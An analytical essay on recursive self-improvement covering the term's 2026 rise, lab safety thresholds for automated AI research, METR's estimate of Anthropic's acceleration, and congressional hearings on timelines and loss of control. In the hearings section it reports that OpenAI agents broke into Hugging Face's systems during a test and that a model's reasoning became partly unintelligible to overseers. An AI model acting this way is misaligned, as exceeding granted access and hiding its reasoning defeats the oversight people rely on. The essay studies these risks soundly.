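The policy writer Dean Ball published a two-part essay called *On Recursive Self-Improvement* in February 2026. The first part was subtitled "Thoughts on the automation of AI research", so he was already treating the two as the same subject. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase "erupted on social media" after Anthropic reported on how much of its code AI was writing. Explainers for general readers soon followed, with *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) in *Time* on 7 August and *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) in Axios on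 22 September. The name itself had become a topic by 18 November, when Mowshowitz included a post by Ball on "RSI nomenclature" in a survey of the debate.

These titles are evidence that the term had become common, but they are not counts, so they cannot show that people used "takeoff" any less. People still used the older terms. When the economics blogger Noah Smith introduced a sceptical guest post in September, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he wrote that many people in AI expect a "fast takeoff" or "FOOM" as AI gets better at improving itself. He used RSI for the process and the older terms for its feared result. Two months later, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) reported that almost every discussion of AI safety he heard in San Francisco was about whether RSI was near, and doubted that this was the right discussion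 to have.

That division of labour probably explains much of the change. FOOM and fast takeoff describe an event that has not happened, so companies have nothing to report about them. RSI in the wide sense describes work that AI companies do every day and can measure, such as writing code and running experiments. People can also agree that RSI in this sense is under way while disagreeing about how fast it will go, so even someone who considers FOOM absurd can use the term without embarrassment.

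People disagree about whether RSI exists yet because they define it differently. Scribner defines it as an AI's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance", and reports that it does not exist yet. Turing Post's *What is Recursive Self-Improvement?* defines it as AI improving the systems that develop future AI, with each improvement helping the next round of research, and accepts that people still set the goals and check the results. A laboratory where AI runs most experiments under human direction has some RSI under Turing Post's definition but none under Scribner's.

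Scribner traces the idea to Good's paper, and this makes the wide sense of the term look like the original one. That is partly fair, because Good's machines designed successors rather than editing themselves. But an AI company in 2026 started with tools that helped its programmers, not with Good's ultraintelligent machine.

### Is the term a sales pitch?

Heusser accuses AI companies of having "subtly changed the definition" of recursive self-improvement. The definition has changed, but the companies did not start the change, because Bostrom's wording already covered an AI designing a new version of itself. Favaro and Clark also stated their definition openly. A better complaint is that the broad definition is easy to meet in part, while the phrase still suggests the more dramatic narrow one.

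GV, Google's venture capital arm, for example, explains in *Recursive Superintelligence* why it helped lead a $650 million investment in a company of that name, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV argues that the loop of self-improvement can close because "AI is code, and now AI can code." The slogan blurs Lermen's distinction. Code trains and runs a language model, but most of what the model has learned is stored in its billions of numerical settings. An AI can rewrite that code without understanding any of the settings.

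Clark uses the term more loosely still in *Import AI 482*, writing that a new benchmark for optimising the low-level programs that run on Huawei's chips will help China "do its own form of RSI". Optimising these programs does help AI research by making AI run faster, but it closely resembles the optimising compiler that Yudkowsky used in 2008 as his example of self-improvement that stops after one round.

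In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is supposed to be. He makes the commercial point mostly by listing facts together: METR had just published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence, and the company was about to sell shares to the public that same week, hoping for a $1.4 trillion valuation.

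Salvaggio's technical objection is that recent gains come largely from training on tasks with answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Training then reinforces the kind of text that led to correct answers. He doubts that ability at such tasks extends to everything an AI would need to improve itself. He also argues that a self-improvement loop needs variety from outside, because many copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas. He compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

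He supports this with an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to a major AI conference. The agents had to design and run their own experiments, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and abandoning failed approaches. This is a serious problem for the claim that AI already does AI research. It is weaker evidence about the next generation of models, and it does not count against the prosaic version of RSI, in which people can still choose the hypotheses.

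invertedpassion replies to criticisms of this kind by granting most of the premises. Anthropic does have a financial interest in appearing to accelerate, and it did withhold important data. But he thinks "a crude form" of recursive improvement is already happening, whatever its end point turns out to be. To automate part of a private equity deal, for example, a data company hires an expert to design a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and rules for judging success. The laboratory then trains its agents there. Agents can now help to interview the expert and build the office, so better agents produce more training for their successors.

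This partly answers Salvaggio, because such simulations turn work that was hard to grade into work that a computer can score. But his point partly stands, since the expert still supplies the knowledge and the variety therefore still comes from outside the loop. Whether one calls this RSI matters less than whether the speed-up compounds, which has to be measured.

Narayanan argues that "task delegation ≠ task automation ≠ process automation ≠ faster progress", and that faster progress is not the same as recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. A programmer can hand a task to an AI and still check every line. An AI can do every well-specified task in a project while people do the vaguer work between the tasks, such as deciding what to try next. Individual researchers can produce more while their field slows down, which he thinks has been happening in science for some time.

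Narayanan's main precedent is software. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but he reports that they ship products only moderately faster and still need engineers. Unlike accounting software, an AI company's product can do the work of the company's own staff, so a better product speeds up development of the next one. This feedback loop does not remove the human bottleneck Narayanan describes, and he thinks the bottleneck is worth keeping because it is how people stay in control.

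### Where routine development ends

Critics and enthusiasts have both started to write about "full RSI". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that a naive extrapolation put it less than a year away. In his later survey he accepted that RSI does not begin at "8:52am on a Tuesday", but he still found it useful to speak of the point where it has clearly begun in earnest. At that point, people are increasingly out of the loop, and progress is accelerating in a way that should continue through what would once have been many years of advances. Narayanan, who expects no explosion soon, uses the term for a closed process in which people no longer have enough opportunities to intervene. He considers full RSI a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses.

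*Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Krystal Jackson, is the first part of a series from a programme on the subject at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. Jackson discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from "true" recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Yudkowsky had also used the word "true" in his chapter, but for an AI that had come to understand itself. Jackson needs a distinction that a regulator or safety team could apply to companies whose systems may have no such understanding.

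A rule that counted any help from AI as recursive self-improvement (RSI) would cover almost the whole industry, since programmers have used software to build better software for decades. A rule that required complete autonomy could be too easy to avoid. For example, an AI might choose the experiments, write the code, and train and evaluate its successor, while a manager approves each training run after spending ten minutes on a one-page summary. The manager's role means this is not "fully autonomous" development in Favaro and Clark's sense, but it may be full RSI in Narayanan's if such a brief review gives nobody a real chance to change the outcome.

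## Self-improvement thresholds and measured speed-ups

AI companies have had to set such thresholds themselves since 2023, when they began to publish safety policies. These policies list abilities that a model might acquire and the precautions the company will take if it does. Most of the listed abilities are obviously dangerous, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. The ability to do AI research is dangerous mainly because it could bring the others sooner than anyone has prepared for. A policy that covers AI research has to specify how much progress must speed up before the company acts, and the baseline against which to measure the speed-up.

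### Where the companies drew the line

The table gives the thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (second version, April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026).

| Threshold | What has to happen | Compared with | Precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer | The same researchers in 2024 | Safeguards before release |
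| OpenAI, Critical | AI fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman AI research scientist or by a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months | Progress in 2024 | Safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic | The company observes or expects AI progress to be twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | The fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research | Risk Reports, some with outside review |
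| Google DeepMind, acceleration | People have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress is substantially faster | "Historical rates" | A safety case before release or risky internal use, and stronger security |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | Human teams | The same, with stronger security still |

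A safety case is a structured argument that a company has reduced a risk to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind does not require one before developing a model further.

The thresholds differ widely. OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up, so that progress that took 20 weeks in 2024 would take four, while Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling. Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially" and no dates for "historical rates". OpenAI's High level concerns help to researchers, and a model could help them considerably before overall AI progress sped up much.

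The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises OpenAI for never explaining what would make a research scientist "superhuman", or which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level. It adds that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but not for self-improvement. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* likewise finds that Google DeepMind relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. Google DeepMind does have a reason to use internal evidence for self-improvement, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does, whereas they may try harder than its testers to get a model to help with a weapon.

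All three policies have changed. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, put research ability under "model autonomy", alongside the ability to survive and copy itself. Its example of fully autonomous research was a model that finds and confirms a way to double computing efficiency. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policies, confirms that machine learning research was one of Google DeepMind's risk areas from the start, in May 2024. Unlike the 2026 thresholds, that version gave a threefold rise in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of significant acceleration, and suggested that full automation might lead to "hyperbolic growth". In mathematics, hyperbolic growth becomes infinite on a definite date, like the growth in Yudkowsky's 2008 equations.

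Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of changes to its policy. Under the first version, it tested whether models could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025 it separated two thresholds for AI research: the ability to fully automate entry-level research and the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". If a model crossed the entry-level threshold, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like.

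Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The new threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the rate at which AI improves.

By July the baseline had also changed, from the average rate for 2018 to 2024 to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Suppose an index of AI ability rose by an average of 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, and its fastest sustained rate was 15 points a year. The threshold would be 20 points a year under the February wording and 30 under the July wording. A company whose AI improved by 25 points a year would meet the first threshold but not the second.

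### Four numbers for one speed-up

The ambiguity that Anthropic removed in April is common. People report at least four quantities as evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, and these can differ several-fold within the same lab at the same time.

Suppose AI makes 80 per cent of a laboratory's research work ten times faster and does not affect the rest. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 8 hours for the accelerated part and 20 for the remainder. The work as a whole goes

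1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times as fast.

Even if AI did its 80 per cent instantly, the limit would be five times.

Output per employee may rise much more. If programming is the accelerated work and people still spend four-fifths of their time on it, they produce ten times as much code. But they choose experiments and interpret results no faster than before, so much of the extra code may not be useful.

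AI progress rises less. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so she assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power).

With a fixed amount of computing power, making the labour 3.6 times as fast multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by √3.6, or about 1.9. But AI improves through both better algorithms and larger training runs. If algorithms normally supply half of all progress and training runs grow as before, AI improves (1.9 + 1) / 2, or about 1.45, times as fast. If algorithms supply two-thirds, it improves about 1.6 times as fast.

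| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of work that AI takes on | 80 per cent |
| Output per employee, counted in code | 10 times |
| Speed of research work | 3.6 times |
| Speed of AI progress | About 1.5 times |

A headline could accurately report any of these. Only the last is what Anthropic's threshold refers to.

The share of work done by AI is the hardest measure to interpret, because AI changes which work people do. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure for this reason. If AI writes a thousand test programs that nobody would have bothered to write, its share of the programming rises even if the research goes no faster.

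The rate at which AI agents finish research tasks unaided is also easy to misread. Researchers who come to trust the agents may give them harder tasks, so the rate could stay level while the agents improve. Doubling the rate can also save less time than it suggests. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends 20 minutes checking the result, and does the whole task herself if the agent has failed. If agents succeed a quarter of the time, the task takes her about 2.6 hours on average. If they succeed half the time, it takes about 1.8 hours. Doubling the success rate therefore raises the speed-up on this kind of task from about 1.2 times to 1.6 times. The speed-up would be larger if failed attempts saved her some of the work, and smaller if she missed mistakes when checking.

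Output per employee has a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure and found with each that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. A commenter on Kwa's post considered the extreme case in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If programming had previously taken half of researchers' time, even instant coding could then only double their output, so an eightfold rise in code would mean either that the proportions are not fixed or that people are producing code they don't need.

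Measuring how much AI speeds up research requires a comparison with work done without AI, and this has become difficult. METR's trial in early 2025 found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. When METR repeated the exercise, between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR (2026) therefore thought the newer results probably understated the benefit. Surveys tend to overstate it, and METR (2026) warned that respondents may count tasks that AI does quickly but that were not worth doing.

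Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* measures AI's help as "serial labor acceleration", which treats it as making each employee faster rather than adding employees. The difference matters because ten people rarely finish a project ten times as fast as one. The post's low-confidence guess for Anthropic in April 2026 was about 1.55, although staff had given an average of 4 in a survey.

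### When a speed-up sustains itself

None of the four quantities shows whether progress will keep getting faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by nine economists, two of them at METR, tries to answer that question. The METR pair explain in a note that they avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people define it so differently. They asked instead whether the feedback loop is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". They break the loop into separate effects and combine these to get its overall strength.

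A simple example adds one parameter to the definition of a Foom that Google DeepMind borrowed from Erdil and colleagues. Let *A* be the ability of AI. As before, *λ* measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and *β* measures how much harder progress becomes as *A* rises. The new parameter, *a*, measures how much effective research effort rises with *A*. Each is the percentage change that follows from a rise of 1 per cent.

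The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(aλ − β), so it rises by itself if *aλ* is greater than *β* and falls if *aλ* is smaller. Erdil and colleagues in effect set *a* to 1. The METR pair think the most uncertain part of the loop is the link from better AI to faster algorithmic progress, which *a* and *λ* represent here.

Suppose *λ* and *β* are both 0.5, and the first doubling of ability takes 12 months.

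| | *a* = 2 (accelerates) | *a* = 0.5 (fades) |
|---|---|---|
| *aλ* compared with *β* | 1 against 0.5 | 0.25 against 0.5 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 | 14.3 |
| Third | 6 | 17 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 20.2 |
| Fifth | 3 | 24 |

In both columns AI helps to improve AI, starting from the same growth rate. In the left column ability becomes infinite, on paper, after about 41 months. Real values would also change along the way. The two METR researchers say an acceleration could fizzle out for several reasons, including shortages of data, of computing power for experiments and of computing power to run the AI researchers. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

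Companies also add staff and chips every year, so a fading loop would not normally stop progress. If research effort from outside the loop grows steadily, and *aλ* is some fraction *s* of *β*, progress eventually settles at 1 / (1 − *s*) times its rate without feedback. With *s* at 0.5, AI ends up improving twice as fast as it otherwise would and stays at that rate. A loop strong enough to explode would also pass through a doubling, so a measured doubling of AI progress is consistent with either a steady rate or an explosion.

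### METR at Anthropic

METR looked for such a doubling in Anthropic's records, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mainly to analyse the data.

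The main public measure of a speed-up was Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

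Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Adding unreleased internal models raised Anthropic's earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic released Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. With the internal models included, a single jump explains the results poorly.

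METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had influenced the first acceleration in late 2025. It also found that the speed-up had come well before full automation, as AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

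Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the full report, it also includes the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. The public evidence for the speed-up is therefore much stronger than the public evidence for its cause, and a speed-up with an unknown cause is not evidence of a feedback loop. Anthropic also withdrew from a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

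AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the qualifier "well-specified tasks". The omission matters because METR was unsure how far the benchmark gains carry over to messier work.

Cotra estimated how much faster researchers must work for AI to improve twice as fast. Algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast, which would require researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the researcher speed-up must keep growing to maintain the new pace. She estimated that the speed-up needed at present was perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

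A tenfold speed-up is very large. By the arithmetic of the 80 per cent example, AI would have to speed up more than 90 per cent of the work, because a tenth of the work left at its current pace would take up all the time that a tenfold speed-up allows. This is possible, because AI can make a task faster without taking it over. But staff surveys are a poor check on the estimate, for the reasons METR gave in May, and Cotra thought a figure substantially above or below ten was plausible.

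### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

METR had already criticised Anthropic's own February 2026 report on this risk. METR (2026) agreed that the danger from automated research was very low but found the evidence inadequate. According to METR, Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, and the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

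In its public report that August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, but one of less than 2x. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also said the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded 2x. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators.

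These estimates are so uncertain that the difference between a best guess of 1.97 and one of 2.03 reveals almost nothing about the danger, but it determines whether the company has crossed its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

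According to Cotra, Anthropic warned in early November, in the filing for its sale of shares, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared the policy with METR's report and thought Anthropic had already met it.

The policy counts an acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes, so the company could cross the threshold before a doubling appeared in its measurements. There is a good case for this rule, because a company that waited until it was sure of a doubling would need months of data, and its precautions might come too late. But outsiders cannot check an expectation, especially when the company has redacted the forecasts.

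### Naam's doubts

Naam, a futurist and novelist, had argued in September that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He accepted that AI was already helping to improve AI and expected very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, but he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. He argued that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive scores bring sharply diminishing practical returns, and that ideas keep getting harder to find. In his view, each further step takes exponentially more resources, so companies might need better AI just to maintain the present pace.

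METR's report is the strongest reply to that last point. It came out six weeks after Naam's essay and drew on internal models he could not have seen. It also surprised people closer to the subject. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

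The report is weaker evidence against Naam's claim about the strength of the loop. If strength means the fraction *s* in the simple model, a loop that must become five to ten times stronger to run away has an *s* between 0.1 and 0.2, and would eventually make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. METR guesses that AI accounts for a speed-up of 1.8. If that speed-up lasts, it implies an *s* of about 0.44, which is well above Naam's range but less than half the value of 1 needed for a runaway. This comparison assumes that the speed-up has settled. A one-off jump in productivity would make the loop look stronger than it is, and if progress is still accelerating, the true value could be above 1.

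Cotra and Naam both assume that improvements get harder to find and that AI must help more and more to maintain a given pace. Cotra concludes from the measured pace that AI must already be helping enormously and that, if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Naam thinks the growing difficulty explains why so much help has not produced an intelligence explosion. Naam's case is stronger for work with no clear right answer, which METR's benchmarks hardly cover, but Cotra had newer data.

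Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, remained agnostic because the argument rests on many assumptions. Naam acknowledged that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and asked for better data. The METR economists had already published a list of figures they wanted the laboratories to release. The evidence Anthropic redacted includes estimates of its algorithmic progress, which would help to settle how strong the loop is.

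## Timelines and superintelligence before the US Congress

Witnesses before the US Congress usually have about five minutes for an opening statement, which is too little time to explain the small differences in the measured pace of AI progress that a company's safety policy can depend on. Since 2023 they have mostly given a date instead of a probability distribution, and have replaced "takeoff" with plainer phrases such as "loss of control" or AI that improves itself. Members of Congress have adopted some of these phrases and put a few into bills.

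### From licences to a race

Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023, three months after he explained OpenAI's preference for short timelines and a slow takeoff. Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* reproduces the forecaster Peter Wildeford's comparison of that appearance with a later one. In 2023 Altman proposed an American or global agency to license powerful AI systems, and warned, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". The warning supports licensing, since a dangerous system may need a licence however slowly it arrives, but it included no timeline or takeoff speed and so gave senators no particular reason to hurry.

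That July, Amodei told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. This was a timeline for one danger rather than for general intelligence, since an AI could enable such attacks without being an AGI.

In November 2023 Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, submitted a statement to a Senate forum on AI risk. *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) opened with the "transition to a world with smarter-than-human" AI. Yudkowsky had used the terms "hard takeoff" and "superintelligence" when he wrote for the same institute in 2001. Bourgon's phrase is easy to understand without definitions, but it is broader, because it includes AI only slightly smarter than people and a transition of any length.

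William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told senators in September 2024 that AGI might be as little as three years away. Two forecasters could both truthfully say this even if one gave AGI a 10 per cent chance within three years, with a median twenty years away, and the other gave it a 60 per cent chance within three years. A senator who heard them one after the other would think they agreed. The wording is still useful to senators, because three years is half a Senate term and they can compare it with how long Congress takes to pass a law.

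Altman returned in May 2025 for a hearing called *Winning the AI Race* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). He now thought it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a company released a model. Senator Tim Sheehy joked about Terminator and Skynet, then asked the witnesses what they needed from the government to win. Mowshowitz found almost no mention of catastrophic risk in the hearing, and guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a changed mood. A month later, Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started".

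The House hearing of June 2025 was also meant to be about competition with China, but several members used it to ask about AGI. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Mowshowitz's account of the hearing, is based on the video. Clark of Anthropic told the members that "powerful AI" could be "buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". He described it as a major advance on existing systems, like "a country of geniuses in a data center". This description is more informative than "AGI", but Clark gave no probability and no test, and his claim could be true even if nobody had built such a system. By December 2026 the period he named had begun, and there was no agreed way to decide whether he was right.

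Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for the AI Policy Network, distinguished the usual race for economic and military advantage from the race to superintelligence, which he thought everyone might lose, no matter who got there first. Representative Ritchie Torres also spoke of superintelligence but did not repeat Beall's warning. He expected the first country to reach artificial superintelligence (ASI) to become "the superpower of the 21st century".

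Torres's conclusion follows only if takeoff is fast enough to turn a short lead in AI into an overwhelming one, a premise he left out. Calling AI development a "race" makes this premise easy to miss, because most races end when someone crosses the finish line. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued over the premise in 2008.

Representative Nathaniel Moran asked specifically about the strategic surprise that might follow once AI systems could "conduct their own research and development". Other members used looser terms. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip of a rogue machine army and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values, though nobody yet knows how a developer would comply with such a requirement.

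### The hearings of 2026

A House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI on 16 April 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) quotes the members. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat, did not trust Congress to put safeguards in place, and imagined that "we fast forward ten years, and the house is on fire". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but still wanted the government to fund serious safety research.

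Frost worried about whether institutions could respond in the time available, the same concern that made Bostrom care about takeoff speed. He used no technical term for it. Frost's ten years were a figure of speech, however, and in a one-year takeoff his plan to legislate early would need to start well before the trouble was visible.

Congress had a concrete case to consider after July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Early in September, people inside Anthropic warned publicly that AI could end humanity. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency", while eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reported little agreement on whether or how to intervene. The Washington Examiner's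 *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reported that a former Anthropic researcher had admitted that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The forecast, as quoted, gave a timeframe but no probability.

Senator Bernie Sanders invited three researchers to brief senators of both parties on 16 September: Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. In *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, The Next Web contrasted the guest list with the Senate's 2023 forums, where technology executives discussed what rules they could accept. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. The planned topics included a pause in AI development. The hour-long session was private, so the public record does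 not show which forecasts the senators heard.

The public hearing two weeks later was titled *Rogue AI* (Senate Homeland Security Committee, 2026). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* reports that Altman declined to appear (Liu, 2026). Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Around 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thought the leading companies could have a fully automated AI researcher within two years.

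Kokotajlo told the subcommittee that companies were trying to automate the whole research process, not only the coding, and his guess for when they would succeed was "about 50% chance by end of 2028". The text of his talk, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), also defines superintelligence as AI better than the best humans at everything "while also being faster and cheaper". Because he gave a probability, a date and a milestone, people can compare his forecast with later ones. By November, his group thought a closely related milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, would probably arrive in 2027, so the Senate's record was already somewhat out of date.

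He used a comparison with a company instead of the word "takeoff". He said people at the AI labs are now like managers with AI employees. If research is automated, they will be like the board of directors of a company made up entirely of AIs, relying on the AIs' explanations while "everything will be happening faster and faster". The comparison shows why oversight might fail, but it doesn't specify how fast progress would be or whether one company would leave the others behind.

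| Witness | Forecast | Milestone | Forum term used or replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | No date in his warning | AI going "quite wrong" | None |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Two or three years | Much wider ability to carry out biological attacks | A dated danger replaces a timeline to AGI |
| Bourgon, November 2023 | No date in his opening | "Smarter-than-human" AI | Replaces superintelligence; "transition" replaces takeoff |
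| Saunders, September 2024 | As little as three years | AGI | Uses AGI |
| Clark, June 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "Powerful AI" | Replaces AGI |
| Beall, June 2025 | AGI may come soon | AGI and superintelligence | Uses both; adds "race" |
| Hobbhahn, September 2026 | Within two years | Fully automated AI researchers | Replaces AGI with a narrower ability |
| Kokotajlo, September 2026 | About 50 per cent by the end of 2028 | AI that does the whole research process | Uses superintelligence; "AIs that make the AIs" replaces recursive self-improvement |

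The forecasts in the second column are about different things, so they don't show that AGI has stayed two or three years away since 2023, or that the witnesses were therefore unreliable. Only Saunders and Beall referred to AGI by name. Amodei's 2023 forecast was about biology, and the last two are about AI research.

"Loss of control" changes the subject more than a shortened date does, because it describes an outcome rather than the speed of AI progress. The Hugging Face agents got out of control without any takeoff, and a company might keep control of an AI that improved very quickly. Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "our warning shots", which assumes that later systems will have similar faults and much greater ability. He argued for this by saying that capability was improving faster than the tools for monitoring it. The break-in is good evidence of the faults and of weak monitoring,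 but not that AI is about to improve explosively.

The plain terms helped senators ask useful questions. Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could not clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months," meaning that this milestone had already passed, because researchers had found an OpenAI model whose reasoning was partly unintelligible. Gallego also doubted that China, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy.

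Other senators returned to the race with China. Joni Ernst said that if America paused, "we're not going to see China pause", and Gary Peters thought policymakers were caught between two dangers. Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, was more interested in making companies pay for damage their systems cause. A liability rule requires no forecast, which makes it attractive to a committee that can't judge between forecasts. But it applies only after the damage is done, so it gives little protection in the scenario Kokotajlo described.

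Representative Brad Sherman's description of loss of control adds the assumption that the AI would be self-aware. His office's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* presents a bill about the possibility that AI becomes a "creature" with its own objectives, and warns of AI becoming "self-aware". An AI can pursue the wrong goal without being aware of anything, so a reader who thinks machine consciousness is impossible might wrongly dismiss the danger of losing control.

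### Officials who read *AI 2027*

Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company automates its own research. Axios' *First look* (2026) also reports that he read it. There is much less evidence that members of Congress have read it, though some heard the forecasts when Kokotajlo testified to a subcommittee. Even those who have read the scenario may not accept its dates.

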